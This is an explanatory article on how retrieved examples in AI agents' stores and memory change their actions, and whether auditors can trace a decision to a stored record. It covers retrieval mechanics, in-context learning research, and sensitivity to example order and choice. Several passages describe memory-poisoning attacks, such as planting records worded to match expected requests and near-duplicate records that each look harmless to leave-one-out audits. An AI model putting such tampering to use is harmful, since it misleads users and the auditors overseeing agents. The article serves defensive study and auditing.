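# How retrieved examples change what AI agents do, and whether the cause can be traced

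## How stored examples reach a model

Many AI agents keep a store of past cases, retrieve those that resemble the current task, and give them to a language model as examples. A customer-service agent deciding on a refund may get two earlier refund decisions, and a coding agent may get the log of a similar bug it once fixed. This lets developers correct an agent's behaviour by adding a case, without retraining anything. It also means that anyone who changes the store can change what the agent does. Some terms are needed to discuss how large this effect is and whether an auditor can later find the stored case behind a particular action.

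### Models, prompts and agents

A large language model takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it. Its weights (or parameters) are the numbers, billions of them in large models, that determine how it continues any prompt. Training sets the weights and they stay fixed afterward, so a deployed model does not learn in the ordinary machine-learning sense while it generates text, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. The model also retains nothing between calls, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposed a common framework for describing agents, calls language models "stateless". For a model to take account of something from an earlier call, software has to put it in the current prompt.

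An agent is a model working in a loop with its surroundings. In the most common design, ReAct, the model writes a thought and an action, such as a query to an order database. The surrounding software executes the action and appends the result, the observation, to the prompt, and the model continues from there until the task ends. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write one turn of the loop roughly as

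(r, a) ~ P( · | c, h)

where r is the next thought, a the next action, c the context (general instructions plus a description of the task) and h the history of thoughts, actions and observations so far. The symbol ~ means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, so two runs on an identical prompt can differ. The complete record of one task is a *trajectory*. The general instructions usually sit in a system prompt, which the developer writes once and which stands for every task.

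A *demonstration* is a worked example in the prompt that pairs an input with the response or actions that followed it. *In-context learning* occurs when a model adapts its output to demonstrations with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, made the practice widely known. It tested the model with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100.

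A demonstration for an agent can be an entire trajectory, which takes many tokens to include, or a fragment of one. Gupta and colleagues tried snippets of one or two steps, chosen because a thought in the original trajectory resembled the agent's latest thought. They put each snippet at the very end of the prompt for a single step, then replaced it with the next one.

The simplest way to supply demonstrations is to write a few and put the same ones in every prompt. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternative, in which software picks demonstrations for each query. An auditor can read a fixed set in an afternoon and see every example the agent will ever receive, whereas retrieved examples depend on the task and on what the store holds at that moment. Developers accept this because retrieval works. Gupta and colleagues'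 agent, for example, completed more tasks with a similar past trajectory than with a fixed, hand-written one.

### One retrieval, step by step

Demonstrations come from the *example store*, a collection of saved records. If the agent adds records itself, the store is usually called *memory*. The *retriever* ranks stored records by similarity to the current task and returns the top k, where k is a number the developer sets.

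Before any request arrives, an encoder (a separate, smaller model) turns part of each record, its search key, into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. When a new task comes in, the same encoder turns it into a vector q, and the retriever compares q with each stored vector d by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

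The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The software then pastes the k highest-scoring records into the prompt.

Suppose a shop accepts refund claims for 30 days, and its agent's system prompt leaves later claims about faulty goods to the agent's judgement. A customer writes on day 45 about a leaking kettle. In this example, each case is represented by a vector with two entries. The first measures how much the case concerns a fault, and the second how much it concerns lateness. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, which no one can interpret individually. The kettle request's vector is (0.60, 0.80), and the store of examples holds four cases.

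| Case | What the record contains | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blender stopped working, claim on day 38; agent refused a refund and offered a repair | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| B | Vacuum cleaner rattles, claim on day 70; agent refused a refund and offered store credit | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| C | Unworn coat, claim on day 60; agent refused | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 |
| D | Lamp arrived broken, claim on day 2; agent refunded in full | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

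All these vectors have length 1, so the score for case A is the dot product, 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96. With k = 2, the prompt includes A and B, and both precedents support refusing the money.

Now someone adds case E, a kettle with a faulty switch that was claimed on day 41 and refunded in full. Its vector is (0.69, 0.72) and its similarity to the request is 0.99. E now ranks first and A second, so B is no longer included in the prompt, though it remains unchanged in the store. The closest precedent is now a full refund. One more record like E would push out A as well, and then both precedents would be full refunds. Whether the agent pays still depends on the model.

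A *poisoned record* is one that somebody planted or altered to change later behaviour, and the *contamination ratio* is the share of records in the store that are poisoned. If E were poisoned, the ratio here would be one in five. In a store of a thousand records it would be one in a thousand, but E would still fill half the places in this prompt as long as no other record came closer. A low contamination ratio is therefore weak reassurance about any particular task.

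The ranking depends only on the search keys, so neither the correctness of the old decision nor the identity of the record's author affects it. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences against poisoning, notes that similarity ranking never checks trust. Google Cloud's *Retrieve examples*, a page of instructions for a commercial example store, includes an example of this. The sample query is about the weather in New York, and the best match is a stored question about Boston, with a score of about 0.735. The stored answer begins with a tool call that passes New York as the location instead of Boston. This is presumably a mistake in the documentation, but correcting the call would not change the score.

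Products and research systems retrieve examples in different ways. Google's service returns three examples by default. A trading agent in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) also requires a minimum similarity, so it retrieves nothing when no stored example is close enough. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, offers a version that matches keywords instead of vectors. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues compared retrieving once at the start of a task with retrieving again before every action. With the second method, the examples retrieved for an early action may no longer be in the prompt when the agent finishes, even though the action is still in the history.

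### Demonstrations, documents, facts and instructions

Other kinds of text reach the prompt by similar routes. In the refund case, the shop's returns policy would be a document, a note that this customer prefers email would be a stored fact, and "Ask a manager before refunding more than 200 euros" would be a standing instruction. Only the record of what the agent did about the blender is a demonstration, because only it pairs a situation with actions the model can repeat.

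The effect of a text depends partly on how the prompt presents it. The blender record could appear under a heading such as "handle the request as in these cases", or under "past records, for reference". The first heading is an example of *continuation framing*, which presents text as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult.

Researchers have borrowed terms from psychology for some of these differences. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* distinguishes episodic memory (past experience, including input-output pairs and old trajectories), semantic memory (knowledge about the world) and procedural memory (the model's weights and the agent's code). Usage varies, though, and LangChain's documentation gives the system prompt as its example of procedural memory in an agent.

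The term "memory" is even more ambiguous. In their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that papers on agent memory differ drastically in implementation, aims and assumptions, and that researchers often conflate agent memory with retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of fetching documents to ground an answer. Some systems that their designers describe as agent memory were tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions about documents that involves no past conduct. Commercial services mix the categories too. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, a guide to Amazon's agent memory service, describes a store that holds both summaries of past episodes and "reflections", which are lessons the service draws from several episodes and which work more like instructions than cases.

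When a study finds that "memory" changed an agent's behaviour, the memory may have been a false fact or a planted rule rather than a demonstration. Such a finding is good evidence that stored text affects behaviour, but weaker evidence about the effect of demonstrations in particular.

### Written, retrieved, followed

A stored example affects an agent's action only if someone or something writes the record, the retriever later returns it, and the agent follows it. The third step is called *experience-following*, an agent's tendency to repeat the output of a retrieved record when the current task resembles that record's task. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six phases, adding storage, spread between agents, and deletion to these three.

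Malicious content can be saved to an agent's memory without later causing harm. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 test cases on each of 24 agent set-ups. In each case, the agent met malicious content during an ordinary task and might save it. The content persisted in memory in 84.2% of all cases, and the whole chain, from writing through recall and adoption to a harmful result, succeeded in 50.3%. Among only the cases where the content persisted, the later steps succeeded in 59.6%. An *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the person who altered the store intended. Both 50.3% and 59.6% fit this definition, but the second leaves out cases where the content did not persist. An experimenter who puts the record straight into the store skips the first step, so the resulting rate will look higher than an outsider could achieve.

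More parties can take part in writing to the store than in any other step. Developers upload examples. Users add to the store when they tell an agent to remember something, and also when the software automatically summarises their conversation. An agent can save content from web pages and files it reads, and one agent can write to a store that another uses. Writing can also alter the content. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a supplier's payment instruction that is valid until 30 June. An agent saves the account details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice to the obsolete account. Automatic curation can also write to the store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and revises the memories.

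The developer largely controls retrieval by choosing the encoder, the value of k and any threshold. But users also affect it, because the retriever turns their wording into a query, and whoever writes a record can word its key to match the requests they expect. The agent affects retrieval too when its own thoughts serve as the query.

Whether the model follows a retrieved example depends on the model itself, how the developer frames the examples, what the record contains, and the user's current instructions. An agent that follows a bad example may then save the result to memory as a new one. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, therefore counts retrievals of the original entry separately from retrievals of later entries that carry the same content.

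### Why a review of the model can miss the cause

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, give a formula that makes the difficulty plain. The agent draws its action as

a ~ π( a | I, o, m ), with m = Retrieve(M, o)

Here π is the model with its weights, I the standing instruction, o the current observation, M the whole store and m the part of M that retrieval returns. Adding case E to the refund store changes M, and it also changes m for the kettle request. The weights and I stay the same, so a reviewer who compares the model file and the developer's system prompt before and after will find no difference, even though the agent has begun paying late claims.

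Ferraz and colleagues used this property as an experimental control. In one set of tests, every condition ran the same frozen model, and only the retrieved trajectories differed. The software they describe inserts those trajectories into the system prompt at run time, so the model receives a longer prompt than the template a reviewer would find in the code.

Ordinary release procedures may not catch a bad example. According to Google Cloud's *Example Store overview*, new examples become available to an agent as soon as someone uploads them, with no code change or redeployment, so there may be no new version of the agent to review. One store can also serve several agents, and in the AWS service, episodes from different users can share a single namespace, so the person whose request goes wrong may have no connection with the person whose case caused it. Lin and colleagues point out that an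 agent may act on a bad record days or weeks after the session that stored it has closed, so a check that examines one exchange at a time cannot find the cause.

Good records of the store make the cause partly traceable. The service described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* logs every change, including which agent and session a memory came from, and lets developers make a shared store read-only. To track what is retrieved as well as what is written, an operator would also have to save the full prompt at each step. In the kettle case, such a log would show that E and A were both in the prompt when the agent decided to pay, but not whether E was the reason. To find that out, the operator would need *attribution*, which scores how much each piece of context contributed to the output, or *counterfactual replay*, which runs the agent again on the same task with one record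 removed or changed.

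## How examples act inside the model: theory and evidence from internals

To score how much case E contributed to the kettle refund, an auditor has to make an assumption about how the model combines E with the other examples in the prompt. The auditor can score examples one at a time if each adds its own fixed amount, but those scores can be badly wrong if an example's effect depends on the others. Researchers proposed four main accounts of in-context learning between 2021 and 2023, which differ on this point. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested parts of these accounts by intervening inside models.

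Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. A head scores each earlier token by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. It multiplies each earlier token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results. The keys therefore determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the values contain that information.

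### Inferring which task the examples come from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. A biography keeps moving from names to nationalities to occupations, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what kind of document it is in. They call this hidden property the concept. On their account, a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. With a finite list of concepts, the prediction is

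p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

and Bayes' rule makes p(concept | prompt) proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the examples under that concept.

In a simplified version of the refund shop example, only two concepts are possible. A strict shop refunds 10% of late claims about faulty goods, and a lenient shop refunds 80%. Before any examples, the odds are 4 to 1 that the shop is strict. Each refund in the prompt multiplies the odds that the shop is lenient by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, about 0.22.

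| Examples in the prompt | Odds, lenient to strict | Predicted chance of a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals (A and B) | 1 to 81 | 11% |
| One refund, one refusal (E and A) | 4 to 9 | 32% |
| Two refunds (E and another like it) | 16 to 1 | 76% |

Replacing a refusal example with a refund example multiplies the odds of a refund by 36 both times, so the examples' effects add exactly on a logarithmic scale. But the first replacement raises the chance of a refund by 21 percentage points and the second by 44. Even in this idealised case, therefore, there is no single answer to how much E changed what the agent does.

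Xie and colleagues proved that such predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided that the demonstrated task is among those in the training data and is distinct enough from the rest. The proof covers text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple statistical process. Splitting the evidence into one factor per example is only approximate for such text, because unrelated examples strung together do not look like an ordinary document. They also trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind and found that in-context learning emerged, with the hidden concepts in the training text crucial to it. This shows that ordinary next-token training can produce in-context learning, but it does not show that large commercial models work this way.

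### Examples as training data

A rival account compares reading examples to training on them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, considered linear regression, where the task is to predict y from x with a matrix W. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η is the step size and N the number of examples. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

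(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

so each example contributes its own output, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. They proved that a single attention layer can compute exactly this if it omits the step that makes the weights sum to 1. They then trained such a layer on random regression problems with ten examples each, and its predictions were almost identical to those of gradient descent.

In the refund case, a refund counts as +1 and a refusal as −1, each multiplied by its similarity from the earlier table. Cases A and B give −0.96 − 0.94 = −1.90. Replacing B with E gives +0.03, and two records like E give +1.98. Each swap moves the total by about 1.9, whatever else is in the prompt. If models worked like this, an auditor could score a record by its own term and ignore the others. But this holds for only one step. A second step corrects the errors that remain after the first, and those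 errors depend on every example. In the experiments, stacks of several attention layers matched several steps.

von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected this to explain "a limited part of a complex process". Later work on pretrained language models supports their caution. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models label sentences and found a lookup in the prompt, with no step that resembles a gradient update.

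### Copying from an earlier match

In earlier work on lookup, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, an *induction head* attends to the token after the earlier A and makes B more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has copied some information about each token into the next one. They proposed that large models also have a looser version, which works when the earlier passage only resembles the current one. For an agent, this would mean repeating the outcome of the most similar case, which is close to a mechanism for experience-following.

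"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence in large models was mostly correlational, with induction heads appearing at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. The paper measured in-context learning as better prediction late in a text than early in it, which is broader than learning a task from demonstrations.

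*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added causal evidence for somewhat larger models. Zeroing the output of all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences, and severely weakened a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. However, induction heads are well suited to completing artificial sequences, so this result does not show how much they contribute when the examples are refund decisions.

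### A vector that stands for the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model condenses the examples in its prompt into a single vector. They gave a model prompts with examples of one task, such as producing the opposite of a word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then scrambled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer recognisable, restored one head's average output at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The task's *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect, of which there were only ten in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

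Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples made the model perform the task. Across six simple tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector reproduces. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

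The heads involved attended mainly to the outputs in the examples, much as induction heads would, but some did not behave like induction heads on other repeated text. The two mechanisms therefore overlap only partly. A function vector of this kind is also an average over many prompts, so it does not show how the examples in any one prompt combine.

### Whether the contributions add

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took up that question in six open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their tasks pair one word or name with another, such as a country with its capital or a verb with its past tense. They computed a separate function vector v for each prompt. To isolate the part due to example i, they blocked the last token from attending to anything except that example and the new input, which gave a vector vᵢ. They then tested whether the full vector is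 a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The same set of weights was used for a whole batch of prompts, so each weight depends on an example's position and cannot adapt to individual prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum pointed almost the same way as the real vector (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925) and explained at least 87.5% of its variation. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples reproduced most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 examples, the sum reached 82% to 112% of the real vector's accuracy.

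In a control experiment, the sum was built from the examples of other prompts, and the similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85 because all examples of one task have much in common. Much of the good fit therefore comes from the task in general. An auditor needs the remaining part, which distinguishes one example from another.

The weights are where the examples interact. Some of the prompts mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones. "Make → made" shows that the task is to form the past tense, whereas "let → let" would fit equally well if the task were to repeat the word. Wang and colleagues compared the intact model with a version in which the examples could not attend to one another. These are the weights for prompts with five examples in Gemma 2 2B:

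| Position | Example | Weight when examples are isolated | Weight in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | clear | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | clear | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

The last example, "let → let", has the largest weight in isolation but almost none in the intact model. This partly fits the Bayesian account, since the example is equally probable under both tasks and so should not shift the odds between them. But that account would give it no influence regardless of the other examples, whereas the model discounts it only after comparing it with earlier ones. The ambiguous example in first position has no earlier examples to attend to, and it keeps a weight of 0.21.

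The result also differs from the gradient-descent formula, which gives an example more weight the closer its input is to the new one, because here examples had more influence when they made the task clear. Most of the change came from shifts in where the heads attended. These shifts improved the function vector in 146 of 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt layout. Changes in the information taken from the examples were the only source of improvement in 3.

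So the contributions add approximately once the weights are known, but the weights depend on the other examples. An example's vector may also contain information from earlier examples, so subtracting it from the total is not equivalent to deleting the example from the prompt. The near-linear sum describes only one stage of the computation, and Wang and colleagues say that examples may still compete in later layers.

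### Where examples take effect

Gao and Gao traced how examples lead to an answer in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts contained sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They made pairs of prompts that differed in one place, copied internal activations from one to the other, and measured how the answer changed.

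They found that each label token works like an entry in a small table, where the key is the category of the preceding sentence and the value is the label itself. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the category into the label token. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers attend to keys of the same category and copy their labels. These heads act like induction heads that match on a category rather than on a word.

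One of their interventions resembles a poisoned record. They replaced the sentence in one of six examples with one from the opposite category but kept the original label, so that the example contradicted the other five. This shifted the model's preference away from the right answer by 2.87 nats (a logarithmic unit), which means the ratio of the two labels' probabilities changed by a factor of about 18. In other models and sets of prompts, the shift ranged from 0.23 to about 2 nats. Replacing the sentence with another from the same category caused a shift of only 0.08 nats. One contradictory example can have a large effect, but the size varies so much that a figure from one model is a poor guide to another.

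Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, reached a similar conclusion about location using different models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and real data. The models classified film-review sentences by sentiment and sorted questions into six types. The researchers compared prompts that differed only in which label stood for which class. The models followed the new assignment in 79% to 85% of the sentiment cases and 66% to 73% of the question cases. Transferring the contribution of the label tokens from one prompt to its counterpart reproduced 91% to 99% of the examples' total effect on the scores, compared with 2% to 11% for the input sentences.

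The input sentences still matter. In Gao and Gao's experiments, changing a sentence changed the answer by altering what the label token contained. An audit tool that highlights the tokens a model attended to might therefore mark "refunded in full" but nothing in the description of the broken kettle, even though that description determined whether the model used the outcome. Scoring whole records avoids this error.

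Chen and colleagues also scrambled the pairing of inputs and labels while keeping all of them in the prompt. The share of answers that followed the rule fell to between 42% and 54% for sentiment and between 17% and 26% for questions, close to the result with no examples. This shows that the models use the pairings. Chen and colleagues further conclude that the model infers the rule from relations across the demonstrations. If so, no single example would contain the rule, and scores for single examples would be misleading. But scrambling also destroys the relation between input and label within each example. The purely additive sum of von Oswald and colleagues would fail the same test, because mismatched terms cancel out, so the experiment leaves open whether examples contribute independently.

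### What a score for one example can miss

Gao and Gao found better evidence of interaction. The heads that look up labels do so reliably only if some label occurs more than once in the prompt. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per category, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still retrieve a label that occurred only once if the other labels repeated, so retrieval depends on the prompt as a whole. When no label repeats, the heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which contains nothing useful. The strength of the effect varies by model. On prompts without repeated labels, Llama still produced one of the labels 67% of the time, and Qwen did so 10% of the time.

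Because of this switch, removing one of two examples that share a label can also stop the model from using the other. *Leave-one-out* scoring would then attribute the whole loss to the removed example.

Redundant examples cause the opposite error. Gao and Gao found that a head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples. One head gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. If one of the nine is removed, the remaining eight should take over most of its share. The Bayesian shop illustrates the effect on leave-one-out scores. With three refunds in the prompt, the predicted chance of a refund is 79%. Removing any one of them lowers it only to 76%, so each gets a score of less than 4 points. Removing all three lowers it to 24%. The individual scores add up to about 11 points, while the joint effect is 55. If someone planted three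 near-identical records, each could therefore look almost harmless to an auditor. *Shapley values* partly correct for this by averaging an example's effect over many combinations of examples, but they take much more computation.

Single scores should work better when the examples are clear and agree about the task. Wang and colleagues found that attention between examples made little difference to the function vector in 48 of 90 combinations of model, task and prompt length when the prompts were clear, compared with 31 of 180 when they were ambiguous. But auditors are most likely to be called in when the examples conflict.

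An example's influence also depends on the model's existing associations. Gao and Gao used labels with real meanings, such as "animal" and "food", and swapped them so that the examples contradicted the words' meanings. This let them separate the effect of the examples (2.7 to 2.9 nats) from the effect of word meaning (2.2 to 2.7 nats), and the two nearly cancelled out. Within the Qwen3 family, the examples had more influence relative to word meaning in larger models. With swapped labels, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had no preference for the answer the examples implied, while the 8-billion-parameter model preferred it by 1.05 nats. The names of an agent's actions, such as "refund" and "refuse", also carry meaning, so upgrading the model could change how strongly the same store of examples affects the agent.

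An example can also register inside the model without determining the answer. Chen and colleagues amplified the examples' contribution in cases where the model had given the wrong label. At sixteen times the normal strength, this corrected 22.5% of the cases, while random changes of the same size corrected none. Other failures happen earlier in the process. Gao and Gao's models never learned to label words by whether they had an even number of letters, or by their third letter, however many examples they received. The models' internal representations did not encode these features in a form that the lookup could use.

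### From short prompts to agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, on tasks where the answer is a word or a label. Researchers use open models because they need access to the internals to intervene in them, and short answers because these let them study a single decision. Wang and colleagues note that longer outputs would require tracking how attention changes from one generated token to the next. Most of the models were also base models, without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. There is some evidence that the findings carry over, since the heads that Gao and Gao identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B had the same function in the version trained to follow instructions.

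The step to agents is much larger, because in a long trajectory no single token has the role of "foo" or "bar", and the agent's own earlier actions can influence the next one just as a retrieved example does. Even modest extrapolation has failed. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how heads divide their attention on prompts with twelve examples. It correctly predicted the pattern when each category had only one example, but with eighteen examples it overestimated the attention to matching examples in more than 90% of heads.

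## Controlled tests of choosing and ordering sound examples

The experiments on model internals used short answers and purpose-built prompts, so they don't show how much retrieved examples change behaviour on realistic tasks. Other researchers measure this by changing which examples a model sees, or their order, while keeping everything else the same, and counting how many tasks have a different outcome. When every example is correct, the count shows how much ordinary variation in retrieval affects outcomes when no one has tampered with the store.

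### Early findings on order and labels

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts two of the first results. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that changing only the order of the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In 2022, Lu and colleagues reported that a good order could bring a model close to the best published results, while a bad order of the same examples left it little better than guessing.

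In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy often fell very little. This suggested that the content of examples matters less than one would expect. Examples seemed mainly to show a model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

Later work qualified this. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which larger models followed labels that contradicted what they had learned in training, but smaller models could not. In the scrambling experiment described in the previous section, mismatched labels also removed nearly all the benefit of the examples. Random labels probably do little harm when a model can already do the task and needs only a reminder of the format.

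### Comparing order with choice

Developers have put far more work into choosing examples than into ordering them, assuming that the choice matters more. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing 10 sets of examples and 10 orders for each task and running every combination on the same 500 test questions. This produced 100 accuracy figures per task, a(i, j), where i is the set and j the order. They sorted each set alphabetically before rearranging it, so that a given order meant the same rearrangement for every set.

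Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy when the set stays the same and the order varies, averaged over the sets:

(1/10) Σᵢ std( a(i,1), …, a(i,10) )

Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation when the order stays the same and the set varies, averaged over the orders:

(1/10) Σⱼ std( a(1,j), …, a(10,j) )

The tasks included sorting news articles by topic, answering multiple-choice questions and solving maths problems, with 8 to 28 examples in each prompt. Across fifteen models, selection sensitivity averaged 0.0225 and order sensitivity 0.0197, or 2.25 and 1.97 percentage points. Replacing the entire set of examples therefore moved accuracy only about 14% more than shuffling the same ones. Some of the models were:

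| Model | Order (points) | Selection (points) | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the study, has the lowest ratio of all fifteen, so its results depended more on order, relative to choice, than any other model's did. Its order effect is not the largest in absolute terms, and much of it comes from two topic-sorting tasks, where it was 6.1 and 3.8 points. On school maths problems it was about 1 point.

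The ratio also varied by task, with selection sensitivity exceeding order sensitivity by 9% in classification and by 46% in maths problems with free-form answers. The design may explain part of this difference, because alphabetical sorting groups classification examples by label. If each set contains two examples per label, as the set sizes suggest, all sets in a given order have the same sequence of labels. Any effect of that sequence would then count toward order sensitivity, not selection sensitivity.

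Some cases are far more extreme than these averages. On a task with 14 categories of encyclopaedia entries, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% over 128 random orders and reached 64.3% with the best one. Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order by trying candidates on a few hundred questions with known answers, but that order did not carry over to other tasks. The best order for one set of maths problems, for example, did no better than a random order on another set. This tuning is hardly possible for an agent that retrieves new examples for each request. Retrieval also changes which examples appear and their order at the same time. In the refund example, adding case E removed B from the prompt and moved A from first place to second.

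The study measured only accuracy on English-language test questions and included no full-size frontier model. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) offer some indirect evidence on newer models. They gave fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, up to 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. The correct answer does not depend on the order of the texts, but every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangements. Models generally did best when texts with the majority label came first. Telling the models to process every text did not consistently help.

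The 40 points are not comparable with the 2 points in "Order Matters", because these texts were data to count and some arrangements were extreme, putting all texts of one kind together. But the result shows that recent models can still give too much weight to what comes early in a long prompt.

### How many answers change

Many individual answers can change even when average accuracy varies by only 2 points. Suppose the refund agent handles 500 claims with its precedents in one order and gets 400 right. With the order reversed, it again gets 400 right, but 50 claims it had decided correctly are now wrong and 50 others are now right. Accuracy is 80% both times, even though 100 customers received a different decision.

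The standard deviation has the same weakness. Suppose that 400 of the claims come out the same way in any order, and that for each of the other 100 the order acts like an independent coin toss. The standard deviation of accuracy is then

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.01

or 1 percentage point, which is about half the average order effect that Li and colleagues measured. Yet any two orders would disagree on about 50 claims, or one in ten. A standard deviation of 0.0197 would require 388 such coin tosses among 500 questions. This is hard to believe, so where the spread is that large, a change of order probably pushes many answers in the same direction, for instance toward one label.

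Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, come closer to measuring individual answers. They put each test question to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 1,000 random sets of examples, one example per label in random order, and recorded how often the model was right. Most questions fell at one of two extremes. The model answered them correctly with almost any examples, or got them wrong with almost any. In between were questions whose outcome depended on the draw:

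| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question types | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| Film reviews, two labels | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| News topics | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 11.2% | 6.0% |

So for 1% to 28% of questions, depending on the task and model, whether the answer was right depended on the examples in the prompt. The true share of answers that depend on the examples may be higher, because a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. An auditor who picks a decision at random will probably find that no particular example was responsible for it. This is less likely to hold for disputed decisions, since people tend to dispute cases that could have gone either way.

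### Methods for choosing examples

The same experiment compared several ways to choose examples and found that most of the benefit came from having any examples at all. Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% over the five tasks with no examples and 73.3% with a random set. BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with the query, raised this to 74.8%. Three methods that train a model to pick examples scored between 71.5% and 73.6%, and two of them did worse than the random set. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was 69.8% with no examples, 77.8% with a random set and 80.5% with BM25.

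Wang and colleagues' own method reached 77.6% and 82.9%. Small classifiers are trained on past trials to predict how difficult a question is and whether a given set of examples will lead to a correct answer. The software then draws random sets until the classifier accepts one, rather than searching for the best set. This requires a stock of questions with known answers, which an organisation may not have for judgement calls such as late refunds. Because the sets are drawn at random, two identical requests can receive different examples, so an auditor could not reconstruct the prompt from the store alone.

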